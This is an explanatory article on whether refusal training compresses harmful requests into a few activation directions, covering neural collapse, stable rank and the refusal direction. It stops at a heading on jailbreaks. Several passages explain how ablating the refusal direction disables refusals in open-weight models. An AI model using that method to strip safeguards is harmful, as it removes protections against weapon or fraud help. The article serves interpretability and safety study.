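# Does refusal training compress harmful requests into a few directions, and does that make refusals fragile?

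## What do neural collapse, refusal directions and low dimension mean?

Refusal training teaches a language model to turn down harmful requests, such as those for help with a weapon or a fraud. A language model is a program that predicts text one piece at a time. At first it will continue almost any prompt, so developers fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples, until it answers ordinary questions and declines dangerous ones. Refusals matter most in models whose weights anyone can download, because the developer can no longer monitor how people use those models.

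Two findings about trained networks are relevant to how refusal works inside a model. In *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) kept training image classifiers after the classifiers had stopped making errors on their training images. The internal vectors for each class of image moved towards a single point, and the points for different classes spread out evenly. They named this pattern neural collapse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) reported that in each of 13 open chat models, one direction in the model's internal space largely switches refusal on and off.

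Refusal training might cause something like neural collapse, because it trains a model to give much the same response to every harmful request, whatever its subject. The model might stop distinguishing among these requests and map them all to nearly the same place. An attacker who found the way from there to the harmless region could then disable refusal for all of them at once. But compression might also help, since Papyan and colleagues saw their classifiers become harder to fool as collapse progressed. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) tries to explain the low dimension of refusal by the wording of the refusals themselves.

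### Activations, layers and refusal training

A language model cuts its input into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each one a vector of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In a transformer, the design behind most current chat models, each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that works on one token at a time. With $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector of token $i$ at the start of layer $l$, the computation is

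$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{Attn}^{(l)}\big(x_{1:i}^{(l)}\big), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \mathrm{MLP}^{(l)}\big(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)}\big).$$

Both parts add their output to the existing vector. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and they call its value for one token at one layer an activation. OLMo 2 1B Instruct, the small open model that Labunets studied, has 16 layers and activations of 2,048 numbers. After the last layer, a matrix converts the activation into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities for the next token.

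An activation of 2,048 numbers is a point in a space of 2,048 dimensions. A few hundred requests therefore form a cloud of points, with a separate cloud for each layer and token position. Researchers studying refusal usually look at the cloud just before the reply begins, when the model has processed the whole request. Arditi and colleagues used the formatting tokens between the request and the reply, and Labunets used the position that predicts the reply's first token.

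In its simplest form, refusal training consists of harmful prompts paired with refusals. For a prompt $x$ and a refusal made of tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, training adjusts the weights to reduce

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}),$$

which makes that refusal a more probable reply to that prompt. Many developers add preference training, in which the model learns from comparisons between better and worse answers, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from scores for its own answers. All of these count as refusal training when they teach a model to decline. None of the usual objectives mentions activations. The training signal concerns the replies, so any geometric pattern among the activations is a by-product.

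### The four properties of neural collapse

Papyan and colleagues trained three standard network designs on seven image datasets, from handwritten digits to ImageNet, with an equal number of training images in every class. Each network computes a last-layer activation for an image, and a linear classifier then picks the class with the highest score. The researchers continued their measurements into the terminal phase of training, their term for the period after the training error reaches zero while the loss keeps falling.

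They named the shrinking of each class onto its mean variability collapse, or NC1. Let $h_{i,c}$ be the activation of example $i$ in class $c$, $\mu_c$ the mean of that class, $\mu_G$ the mean over all classes and $C$ the number of classes. Two matrices describe the scatter within classes and between them:

$$\Sigma_W = \operatorname*{Ave}_{i,c}\,(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)(h_{i,c}-\mu_c)^\top, \qquad \Sigma_B = \operatorname*{Ave}_{c}\,(\mu_c-\mu_G)(\mu_c-\mu_G)^\top.$$

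The measure of collapse is the first relative to the second,

$$\mathrm{NC1} = \frac{1}{C}\,\mathrm{Tr}\big(\Sigma_W \Sigma_B^{\dagger}\big),$$

and it falls towards zero as training goes on. The symbol $\dagger$ marks the pseudoinverse, which inverts $\Sigma_B$ along the directions in which class means differ and drops every other direction. NC1 is therefore a ratio of noise to signal, and it counts only the noise that lies along the signal.

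In NC2, the class means, after subtracting the overall mean, become equal in length, with equal angles between every pair. For $C$ classes, the cosine of each angle is $-1/(C-1)$, the widest spacing that $C$ equally spaced vectors can have. The means of three classes form an equilateral triangle, and those of four form a regular tetrahedron. This shape is called a simplex equiangular tight frame. In NC3, or self-duality, the classifier's weight vectors align with the class means, up to a change of scale. In NC4, the classifier comes to choose whichever class has the nearest mean. Papyan and colleagues also proved that complete NC1 and NC2 imply NC3 and NC4, provided that the classifier either minimizes squared error or maximizes the margin between classes.

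Not all of this carries over to a division of requests into harmful and harmless. NC3 needs a classifier with one weight vector per class, but a chat model's final matrix has one per vocabulary token and none for "harmful". A loose counterpart of NC4 is that the model refuses exactly those requests whose activations lie nearer to the harmful mean than to the harmless one. NC2 is trivial with two classes, because the centred means always point in exactly opposite directions, even in an untrained network. An angle of 180 degrees between the centred "harmful" and "harmless" means is therefore no evidence of collapse. With ten categories of harm NC2 is no longer trivial, but the test has to be how much the individual cosines vary, because their average is nearly fixed in advance. Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, proved that if $K$ vectors have equal lengths after centring on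 their common mean, their average pairwise cosine equals $-1/(K-1)$ whatever their arrangement.

That leaves NC1 as the property worth testing for harmful requests taken as one class.

### The refusal direction, ablation and steering

The refusal direction is the difference between two averages. At a given layer and token position, Arditi and colleagues took the mean activation over 128 harmful instructions and subtracted the mean over 128 harmless ones:

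$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = \frac{r}{\lVert r \rVert}.$$

The length of the vector $r$ is the distance between the two means, and $\hat r$ is the unit vector in the same direction. Each layer and position gives its own candidate vector. They tested the candidates on separate prompts to choose one per model, looking for a vector that suppressed refusal when removed, induced refusal when added, and otherwise changed the model's behaviour little.

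Removal goes by the name of directional ablation. It subtracts from an activation the part that lies along $\hat{r}$:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,\hat{r}^{\top}x.$$

If $\hat r$ is the first axis of a plane, the activation $(5, 2)$ becomes $(0, 2)$. Arditi and colleagues applied the operation at every layer and every token position, so that no layer could write the direction back into the residual stream. Steering adds the direction instead:

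$$x' = x + \alpha r.$$

They set $\alpha = 1$, which moves a harmless request's activation by the full distance between the means, and did this only at the layer from which they had extracted $r$. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) used another method to make a model safer. They subtracted a multiple of a harmfulness direction and then rescaled the activation to its original length.

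Ablation and steering test different things. If the activations for two requests differ only along $\hat r$, ablation makes them identical, and the model loses whatever information the difference carried. Steering shifts both activations by the same amount, which preserves the difference. Adding a direction could therefore induce refusal even if that direction is only one of several ways the model normally arrives at refusal.

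The formula also doesn't guarantee that $r$ has anything to do with refusing, because any two sets of prompts have a difference of means, even long and short ones. Showing that $r$ affects refusal requires an intervention, such as ablation. Labunets computed the vector for the base version of OLMo 2 1B, before fine-tuning, and for its later checkpoints. The base model rarely refused, and ablation changed little. After supervised fine-tuning, the model refused nearly all of the 60 harmful test prompts, and ablation reduced its refusals.

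### Stable rank and effective rank

The activations for $n$ requests form a matrix $M$ with one row per request. Its singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$ describe how much of the data lies along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and $\sigma_k^2$ is the sum of the rows' squared components along direction $k$. The ordinary rank is the number of nonzero singular values. It is nearly useless for real data, because a little noise in every dimension is enough to give the matrix full rank.

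Stable rank weighs the directions by size:

$$\mathrm{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M\rVert_F^2}{\lVert M\rVert_2^2} = \frac{\sum_k \sigma_k^2}{\sigma_1^2}.$$

Stable rank equals 1 when all rows lie along one line, and it equals the ordinary rank when all the nonzero singular values are equal. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives the example of a matrix with singular values 1, 1/2, 1/4 and so on, which has full rank whatever its size but a stable rank that never exceeds 4/3. Stable rank also cannot exceed the number of requests, so 60 requests give a stable rank of at most 60, even in 2,048 dimensions.

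The stable rank depends on which mean is subtracted from the activations. Each row of the matrix that Labunets analysed is a harmful activation minus the harmless mean, $h_i - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$. These rows average to the refusal direction $r$, so the stable rank reflects both the distance between the two groups' means and the scatter within the harmful group. Subtracting the harmful mean instead would leave only the scatter.

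"Effective rank" is a looser term. Roy and Vetterli, in *The Effective Rank*, proposed a definition in 2007 that treats the singular values as shares of a total and takes the exponential of their entropy:

$$\mathrm{erank}(M) = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}.$$

Shah and colleagues used the smallest number of directions that together hold a chosen share $\tau$ of the squared size, often called the energy:

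$$K_\tau = \min\Big\{m : \frac{\sum_{k\le m}\sigma_k^2}{\sum_k \sigma_k^2} \ge \tau\Big\}.$$

They applied the formula to 55 probe vectors, each the weight vector of a small linear classifier trained to recognise one category of harm. The result therefore measures something different from the same formula applied to activations.

The names also overlap. *The low-rank hypothesis of complex systems* (2022) lists both of these definitions, along with stable rank and several others, as effective ranks. Ipsen and Saibaba note that some writers call stable rank "effective rank". *A Bootstrap Method for Spectral Statistics in High-Dimensional Elliptical Models* (2022) uses "stable rank" for a different quantity, $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$ for a covariance matrix $\Sigma$. A report that refusal has "effective rank 1" therefore means little unless it also gives the formula and the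 matrix.

### Shift versus spread: a worked example

Suppose that harmful activations have variance 1 in every dimension, and that their mean lies 5 units from the harmless mean along one axis. Measured from the harmless mean, their average squared length along that axis is $25 + 1 = 26$: 25 from the shift and 1 from the scatter. Along every other axis it is 1. In $D$ dimensions, with many prompts, the stable rank is

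$$\mathrm{sr} = \frac{26 + (D-1)}{26} = \frac{25 + D}{26}.$$

This gives 27/26 (about 1.04) in 2 dimensions and 125/26 (about 4.8) in 100 dimensions, although the same rule generated the cloud in both cases. The table compares this measure with the others. Its last row also assumes that harmless activations have variance 1 in every dimension and that the two groups are the same size.

| Measure | 2 dimensions | 100 dimensions |
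|---|---|---|
| Stable rank, from the harmless mean | 1.04 | 4.8 |
| Stable rank, from the harmful mean | 2 | 100 |
| $\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)^2/\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma^2)$, from the harmless mean | 1.08 | 20.2 |
| Effective rank by entropy, from the harmless mean | 1.56 | 96.1 |
| Effective rank at 95% of energy, from the harmless mean | 1 | 94 |
| NC1 ratio, harmful against harmless | 0.08 | 0.08 |

The same cloud in 100 dimensions has an effective dimension of about 5 or about 96, depending on the definition. Stable rank divides the total energy by the energy in the strongest direction, nearly all of which comes from the shift. Entropy and the 95% threshold give weight to the 99 weak directions, which together hold 99/125 of the energy.

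The harmful activations in this example do not form a compact cluster, even though their stable rank is only 4.8 out of a possible 100. A typical one lies about 10 units (the square root of 100) from the harmful mean, twice the distance between the harmful and harmless means. The activations spread equally in every direction, and the stable rank is low only because their mean has shifted. Deleting the shifted axis, as directional ablation would, raises the stable rank from 4.8 to 99. Ipsen and Saibaba use this kind of increase to show how stable rank differs from ordinary rank, which deleting a column can never raise.

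If the shift grows from 5 units to 50 and the scatter stays the same, the stable rank in 100 dimensions drops to 2600/2501, or about 1.04. It drops to the same number if the shift stays at 5 and the standard deviation in every dimension shrinks from 1 to 0.1, because stable rank depends only on proportions. So a fall in stable rank during refusal training could mean that harmful requests moved closer together, that they moved away from harmless ones as a group, or both.

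NC1 has a related weakness. For two classes of equal size it reduces to $2s^2/\lVert r\rVert^2$, where $s^2$ is the average within-class variance along the refusal direction. Scatter in the other 99 dimensions has no effect on it, which is why the last row of the table does not change. The ratio also falls when the means move apart, even if the classes are no tighter. Showing that a cluster has tightened therefore requires reporting its spread separately, relative to a fixed reference such as the spread of harmless requests or the overall size of the activations.

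Real networks contain shifts of this kind for reasons unrelated to safety. Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, studied activations in networks with ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. Because ReLU's outputs are never negative, their mean is above zero unless they are all zero. This nonzero mean creates one dominant direction that keeps the stable rank small however wide the network is. When they replaced ReLU in a randomly initialised network with an operation whose outputs average close to zero, the stable rank grew in proportion to the width. Low stable rank in raw activations is therefore common and is not, by itself, evidence of refusal training. Subtracting the harmless mean, as Labunets did, removes the part of the mean that all prompts share but leaves the shift between harmless and harmful prompts.

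### Three separate questions

"Refusal is low-dimensional" can be an answer to any of three questions, and the evidence that settles one may leave the others open.

Harmful requests cluster tightly if their within-class spread, the distance of their activations from their own mean, is small. Neural collapse would predict this if "harmful" were a class like those in an image classifier. The spread is measured over the whole harmful group, without needing to know what the requests are about.

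Categories of harm, such as fraud, weapons and hate speech, merge when their means move close together. The variance of all harmful requests is the sum of the variance within categories and the variance between their means, so a tight harmful cluster must have category means that are close together. But close means don't imply a tight cluster, since individual fraud and weapons requests could scatter widely around a shared mean. Whether full neural collapse would merge the categories depends on what training treats as a class. It would merge them if refusal training treats all harmful requests as one class, but would push them as far apart as possible if each category were its own class, as each kind of object is in an image dataset.

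Measuring how many dimensions control refusal requires ablation, steering or similar interventions, because describing the cloud of activations can't show what causes refusal. Labunets notes that a layer can have a high stable rank while its refusal direction hardly affects behaviour, and that another layer with a lower stable rank can mediate refusal strongly. Even with interventions, the count depends on how researchers search. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) looked for cones of directions that all strengthen refusal. Each cone consists of the directions formed by adding non-negative amounts of several perpendicular directions. The team found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested.

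In the 100-dimensional cloud, one direction can completely control refusal even though the harmful requests don't cluster tightly. A model could refuse whenever an activation lies more than halfway from the harmless mean to the harmful one along the shifted axis. That threshold is 2.5 standard deviations from each mean, so if the scatter follows a normal distribution, the model misclassifies about 0.6% of requests in each group. Ablating this direction disables refusal completely, although the harmful requests spread across all 100 dimensions and the categories of harm can be arbitrarily distinct in the other 99.

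If every harmful request collapsed to one point at some layer and token position, that point would be the harmless mean plus $r$. Ablating $\hat r$ would move it exactly onto the ablated harmless mean, so nothing at that layer and position would mark the requests as harmful any more. Complete collapse would therefore leave refusal exposed to the removal of a single vector there, but finding a single vector whose removal stops refusal doesn't prove that the requests have collapsed.

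## Is there reason to expect neural collapse from refusal training?

The reason to expect neural collapse is that refusals closely resemble one another. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, gave two chat models 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful instructions and compared the first five words of the replies. The most common opening began about 1% of replies to harmless instructions and more than 20% of replies to harmful ones. Half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's replies to harmful instructions began "I cannot provide information". This repetition gives harmful requests something close to a class label, and Labunets treats it as a cause of refusal's low dimension.

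There is also a theoretical argument. Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, asked how next-token training would arrange activations if a model could assign any vector to any context, a context being all the tokens so far. They put a small penalty on the size of the vectors and let it shrink to zero, as a stand-in for very long training. Suppose that in the training data two contexts $j$ and $k$ precede exactly the same set of next tokens. Then their activations end up pointing the same way:

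$$\cos(h_j, h_k) \to 1.$$

The tokens in the set can have different frequencies after each context. The part of the activation that encodes those frequencies stays bounded, while the shared part grows without limit and comes to dominate the activation's direction. The team saw this pattern in a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and about 400 distinct contexts, trained almost to the lowest loss the data allowed.

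If every refusal began with the same token, all harmful requests would have the same single possible next token, and the result would apply to them. But the result assumes that activations have at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, while Llama 3.1 has about 128,000 tokens and activations with a few thousand dimensions. The analysis also leaves out the network itself, including whatever a pretrained model has already learned about how weapons differ from fraud.

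*Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) models the network itself. It proves that the lowest-loss solutions for deep transformers with a penalty on large weights are approximately collapsed, and that the approximation tightens with depth. In its experiments on image and language data, deeper networks also showed more collapse. However, the proof only covers the lowest-loss solutions, and a short round of fine-tuning may stop far from any of them.

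The comparison with classification also fits only harmful requests. Harmless requests get many different kinds of answers, so nothing pushes their activations together. NC1 averages the spread of both groups, so if the harmful group shrank to a point while the harmless group and the distance between the means stayed the same, NC1 would fall only by about half.

### Collapse in language models

Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, made the first systematic study of neural collapse in language models. They treated each vocabulary token as a class and the contexts that precede it as the examples of that class. They trained 230 small transformers, with 3.4 million to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of machine-written children's stories.

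Wu and Papyan pointed out that collapse normally appears under four conditions and that language modelling meets none of them. The table compares their account with the choice between refusing and answering. The last column is an inference, since they did not study fine-tuned chat models. An epoch is one pass through the training data.

| Usual condition for collapse | Predicting tokens in TinyStories | Refusing or answering |
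|---|---|---|
| At most one more class than the activation has dimensions | 29,233 tokens, at most 1,024 dimensions | Two outcomes |
| Equally many examples in each class | About 16,000 per token on average, with a standard deviation above 32,000 | Depends on the developer's mix of prompts |
| Similar inputs have the same label | A comma follows "Once upon a time" only three-quarters of the time | Nearly every harmful prompt comes with a refusal |
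| Training continues past zero error | 1 to 10 epochs | Usually a few epochs |

Refusal training therefore meets the first and third conditions much better than ordinary language modelling does, and is no better on the fourth.

Wu and Papyan found movement towards collapse even under poor conditions. Wider models and longer training reduced the spread within each token's class, relative to the distance between classes, and models with less spread predicted unseen text better. There were too many class means to form a simplex, but they did spread more evenly in all directions. Choosing the token with the nearest class mean also matched the model's own prediction more often. However, the output weights did not line up with the class means, and the within-class spread never vanished.

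Some of the collapse that Wu and Papyan saw in larger models could come from how they measured it. They divided the variance within classes by the fourth power of the distance between class means. Doubling every activation multiplies the variance by 4 and the fourth power by 16, so the measure falls to a quarter even though the arrangement is the same. They also found that the class means got longer as models got wider. Abrahao used the same kind of measure in an earlier version of *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* and reported a 145-fold improvement with size in the Pythia models, but a factor of 64 came from the larger number of dimensions. Dividing by the squared distance instead made the trend flat or slightly reversed.

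### Where the variance goes

To avoid this problem, Abrahao split the total variance into shares, which have no units. The data came from 14 pretrained models in the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, run on Wikipedia text. Abrahao took activations from the second-to-last layer and grouped them by the next token. A clustering algorithm then sorted the tokens into ten categories of words, which are unrelated to kinds of harm.

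Let $n_c$ be the number of contexts that precede token $c$, $\sigma_c^2$ the variance of their activations and $\mu_c$ their mean. Let $m_k$ be the mean of category $k$, $N_k$ the number of contexts in it, $k(c)$ the category of token $c$ and $\mu_G$ the overall mean. The total is then exactly

$$\sum_c n_c\sigma_c^2 \;+\; \sum_c n_c\lVert \mu_c - m_{k(c)}\rVert^2 \;+\; \sum_k N_k\lVert m_k-\mu_G\rVert^2 .$$

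The first term, the variance among contexts with the same next token, would be zero under complete collapse. In 13 of the 14 models, it made up 79 to 91% of the total variance. Differences between tokens in the same category made up 4 to 13%, and differences between categories made up 4 to 12%. The exception was GPT-2 XL, whose category means lie almost along one line. Its first term made up 69% of the total, and differences between categories made up 28%. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size, and they barely changed when Abrahao raised the number of tokens covered from about 500 to about 25,000.

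Contexts with the same next token can stay far apart, which seems to weaken the argument that harmful requests will merge because their refusals start alike. But in ordinary text, two contexts that precede "the" may make it likely to very different degrees and allow quite different alternatives, so the model needs different activations for them. After refusal training, two harmful requests can require nearly the same probabilities over the whole vocabulary, with almost all of the weight on one token. Abrahao did not measure any instruction-tuned models, so we can't assume the 79 to 91% figure applies to them.

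Abrahao's centring identity, which fixes the average cosine between category means in advance, has a short proof. The centred vectors $v_1,\dots,v_K$ add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is zero too:

$$0=\Big\lVert\sum_k v_k\Big\rVert^2=\sum_k\lVert v_k\rVert^2+\sum_{j\ne k} v_j^\top v_k .$$

If the vectors all have the same length, dividing by that length squared gives $K + K(K-1)\,\overline{\cos}=0$, where $\overline{\cos}$ is the average cosine between pairs, so the average must be $-1/(K-1)$. In an earlier version, Abrahao found an average of about −0.10 for ten word categories and interpreted it as a sign of a simplex, for which the value is −0.111. Random groupings of the same tokens scored as well or better.

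Tight clusters can mislead in much the same way. Abrahao ran the clustering algorithm on random points with the same covariance as the real activations but no linguistic structure. The random points reproduced 57 to 92% of the apparent tightness, because the algorithm splits any elongated cloud of points into compact groups.

### The information floor

Abrahao attributes the remaining variance to the model storing information about the context. If the context helps determine which token comes next, contexts that lead to different next tokens cannot all have the same activation. Abrahao turned this into a lower bound on the spread and proved it for a choice between two tokens $a$ and $b$.

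Let $q(h)$ be the probability of $a$ rather than $b$ when the activation is $h$, and let $\bar q$ be its average over contexts. Let $I$ be the mutual information between context and token, meaning how much knowing the context reduces uncertainty about which of the two comes next. Let $D$ be the average squared distance of the activations from their mean, and $u$ the difference between the output weight vectors for $a$ and $b$, with length at most $R$. Then

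$$D \;\ge\; \frac{16\,\bar q(1-\bar q)}{R^2}\, I .$$

The proof has three steps. If the context carries information $I$, then $q$ varies across contexts with variance at least $\bar q(1-\bar q)I$. The probability $q$ is an S-shaped function of $u^\top h$ with slope at most 1/4, so the variance of $u^\top h$ is at least 16 times the variance of $q$. The variance of $u^\top h$ can't exceed $R^2D$, because $u$ has length at most $R$.

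Suppose the two tokens are equally common and the context almost determines which one comes next. Then $I$ is close to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, and $D$ must be at least about $2.8/R^2$. With a 90–10 split, the bound drops to about $0.47/R^2$. If the context doesn't help predict the next token, $I$ and the bound are both zero.

The floor rules out exact collapse whenever $I$ is positive, but it is little help in predicting how much spread to expect. Larger output weights lower the floor, since they let the model turn a small difference between activations into a large difference in probability. Abrahao checked the version of the inequality for $u^\top h$ on 286 pairs of tokens, and the typical variance was 21 times the minimum. The total variance within a word category did not follow $I$ at all, but the spread among the mean activations of the category's different tokens did, in all 16 combinations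 of model and grouping that Abrahao tested. The floor is still a conjecture for more than two tokens, and Abrahao expects it to be far weaker for large groups.

### What the floor implies for refusals

Applying the floor to refusals is an inference from the proof, and Abrahao did not test it. Here the contexts are harmful requests, and the relevant position is the one that predicts the first token of the reply. If every refusal opens with "I", the request provides no information about that token, so the floor is zero and all harmful requests could share one activation without making the prediction worse.

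The same holds if the model opens with "I" or "Sorry" at random, with the same odds for every request, because the request then doesn't help predict the opening. The floor rises above zero only when the choice depends on the request, for example if the model opens with "Sorry" when someone mentions self-harm and "I" when someone is planning a fraud.

A floor of zero permits collapse but doesn't force it. A pretrained model already gives different topics different activations. Differences that don't change the output probabilities don't raise the training loss, so refusal training doesn't directly push the model to remove them. In Zhao and Behnia's analysis, the penalty on the size of the activations removes these differences. Developers more often penalize the size of the weights, which affects activations only indirectly.

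Some spread has to remain at later tokens where the right word depends on the request. Suppose one refusal reads "I can't help with making explosives" and another "I can't help with making malware". At the position that predicts the final word, the right word differs between the two requests, so the proved lower bound on spread applies to that pair.

The model doesn't have to keep the request's topic at the opening position, however, because it can use attention to retrieve the topic from the request later. The final layer's activation at the opening position affects only the opening token, so topic information is least useful there. Earlier layers at that position also supply information to later tokens, so training is more likely to keep topics distinct in those layers. If refusal training does produce collapse, it is therefore most likely to appear in the final layer, just before the reply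 begins, in a model whose refusals all start the same way.

### Does fine-tuning last long enough?

A common objection is that neural collapse takes a very long time. In image classifiers it occurs in the terminal phase of training, but developers rarely train language models for more than a few epochs.

*Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) tracked how activations changed during training in small transformers trained on artificial languages. In the simplest language, each input combined an arbitrary number, a shade and a shape, such as "dark red" and "small circle", and the correct output was one of eight labels, such as "red circle". After 30 epochs, the activations for red circles were close to those for red squares, although the two had different labels and nothing in the training objective linked them. By epoch 10,000, this similarity had faded and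 the activations depended mostly on the label. Two more complex languages showed a less complete version of the same shift. Dependence on the label was generally strongest near the output, while earlier layers could still reflect meaning, which fits the expectation that collapse would start in the final layer.

These models saw the same few hundred or few thousand examples repeatedly. Pretraining mostly uses fresh text, and Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis leave open whether their result extends to it. Abrahao's measurements suggest that it doesn't. In saved checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B, the base model behind the chat model that Labunets studied, variance among contexts with the same next token fell from 99% of the total variance at the start of training to 73% after about a billion tokens. Training then continued to 4 trillion tokens without bringing the model closer to collapse, and the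 share rose to 80%.

Fine-tuning a pretrained model as a classifier is closer to refusal training. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, did this with BERT, an older language model, and ResNet-50, an image network. One of the BERT tasks was to label online comments as toxic or neutral, which resembles separating harmful from harmless requests. They didn't find neural collapse, though they had expected it because their explanation of why retraining only the last layer can help with rare groups relied on it. On all four datasets, NC1 fell during the first few epochs and then levelled off, and still wasn't approaching zero after more than three times the standard amount of training. Swin-Tiny, a small image transformer, gave the same result on the two image datasets.

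This is the most relevant negative evidence, but it may not rule out collapse. For one of the BERT tasks, Hill and colleagues list 98,304 numbers per example. Each BERT activation has 768 numbers, so that is enough for 128 activations, apparently one for every token in the input. In a classifier, only one summary vector needs to collapse. The activations for the individual words could stay spread out and keep NC1 high even if that vector had collapsed.

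Refusals may also reach the late phase of training sooner than most behaviour. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer every harmful prompt with the same refusal, it reproduced the wording almost perfectly within about 100 steps, even on prompts outside the training set. It learned a fixed but irrelevant sentence about as quickly. With such a simple target, most of the fine-tuning happens after the model has stopped making errors. But by then the loss on refusals is close to zero and changes the weights only slightly, so a few more epochs may not shrink the harmful group much further.

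## Do harmful requests cluster more tightly after refusal training?

The first detailed measurements came from a toy model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer of about three million parameters on an artificial language. Each input combines operators, which stand for tasks such as "design", with operands, which stand for things such as "cycle" or "bomb". An operator replaces every operand token with another by a fixed rule, and the model learns to output the result.

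Whether a request is unsafe depends on the combination of operator and operand. Designing a bomb is unsafe, but designing a cycle or giving the history of bombs is not. To reproduce this, the team split the operands into two groups. Eight of the ten operators gave a safe input with operands from the first group, but only two did with operands from the second. During safety fine-tuning, the model learned to carry out safe tasks as before and to answer every unsafe input with a single "null" token, repeated. These refusals were identical, whereas real ones are only similar, so if refusal training causes collapse anywhere, it should do so here.

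The team compared supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization (DPO), and unlearning, each at two learning rates. Unlearning penalizes the model directly for producing the unwanted output.

### Separation grew, but spread is another matter

Jain and colleagues measured activations inside each MLP, after its nonlinear step, rather than in the residual stream. For an input with activation $a$, and with $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ for the unsafe and safe means, they computed

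$$\tau = \lVert a-\mu_U\rVert - \lVert a-\mu_S\rVert .$$

$\tau$ is positive for inputs nearer to the safe mean and negative for inputs nearer to the unsafe mean. The measure of separation is the average $\tau$ of safe inputs minus the average $\tau$ of unsafe inputs. Separation was largest in the deeper layers. DPO and unlearning produced more of it than supervised fine-tuning, and the higher learning rate produced more than the lower one.

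They repeated the test on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B, using 500 safe and 500 unsafe short instructions built on the same pattern. The safe and unsafe instructions formed separate clusters in the chat versions but not in the base versions. But the chat versions had gone through both instruction tuning and safety training, and Meta did not release a version with only instruction tuning, so the comparison can't show which stage separated the clusters.

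Greater separation does not imply tighter clusters either. In the earlier example, two clouds in 100 dimensions have variance 1 in each dimension and means 5 units apart. A typical activation lies 10 units from its own mean and about 11.2 from the other, which gives a separation of about 2.4. Halving the standard deviation in every dimension raises the separation to 4.1. Moving the means from 5 to 6.8 units apart has about the same effect with no change in scatter, as does making every activation 75% longer, which changes only the scale of the arrangement.

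### The null-space account

Jain and colleagues traced the separation to a small change in the weights. Let $W$ be the first weight matrix of an MLP before safety fine-tuning and $\Delta W$ the change that fine-tuning makes. For an input vector $a$, the layer now computes

$$(W+\Delta W)\,a = Wa + \Delta W a .$$

The null space of $W^\top$ is the set of vectors that $W^\top$ maps to zero, which are the output directions that $W$ can never produce. The outputs of the change, $\Delta W$, lay mostly in this space. $\Delta W$ responded strongly to unsafe inputs and hardly at all to safe ones, so it left the layer's outputs for safe inputs almost unchanged but added a component, mostly in these new directions, to its outputs for unsafe inputs.

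The high overlap with the null space is weak evidence by itself, because a random direction would also overlap heavily. In the toy model, $W$ maps 192 numbers to 768, so its outputs cannot reach at least 576 dimensions, and a random direction would have about 87% of its length in those dimensions. It is stronger evidence that further training on ordinary instructions produced clearly less overlap. The team also scaled the weight change, replacing $\Delta W$ with $\alpha\,\Delta W$. Raising $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and beyond pushed the clusters further apart, so the weight change causes the separation.

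This mechanism moves unsafe inputs away from safe ones, but that is no reason to expect the unsafe inputs to move closer to each other. The original term $Wa$ remains, and so do the differences between unsafe inputs that it carried. The new term $\Delta Wa$ is nearly perpendicular to $Wa$, so it can hardly cancel those differences, and any variation in it adds to them. This argument applies to a single layer whose inputs stay the same. Fine-tuning also changes earlier layers, which could remove some of the differences before they reach this layer.

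### Shrinking or stretching?

The closest measurement to within-class spread is the covariance matrix of the unsafe activations, which records how much they vary around their own mean in each direction. In the last block of the toy model, after DPO at the higher learning rate, one direction accounted for about 62% of the variance in unsafe activations, compared with 12% for the strongest direction in safe activations. These shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.6 and 8.3, measured from each group's own mean.

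A cloud of points can end up with 62% of its variance along one axis in two opposite ways. If it starts with variance 1 in each of 100 dimensions, the variance along one axis could grow to about 160, raising the total from 100 to about 260. Or, as neural collapse predicts, the variance in the other 99 dimensions could shrink until the total was only 1.6.

Jain and colleagues conclude in their appendix that safety fine-tuning lowers the spread of unsafe features, but their caption for the accompanying plot describes a greater spread in a single direction. Their main text supports the caption. It reports that training changes the largest singular value of the unsafe covariance most, and that this value grows until it dominates. So training changes the shape of the unsafe cluster in the toy model, probably by stretching it, and possibly because $\Delta W$ pushes all unsafe inputs the same way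 but some much harder than others.

The model's outputs did become more uniform. The team measured how much the model's highest output score changes when the input changes slightly. This sensitivity fell for unsafe inputs and rose for safe ones. This is expected when every unsafe input has the same correct answer, and it is compatible with activations that remain spread out.

### Jailbreaks that look safe

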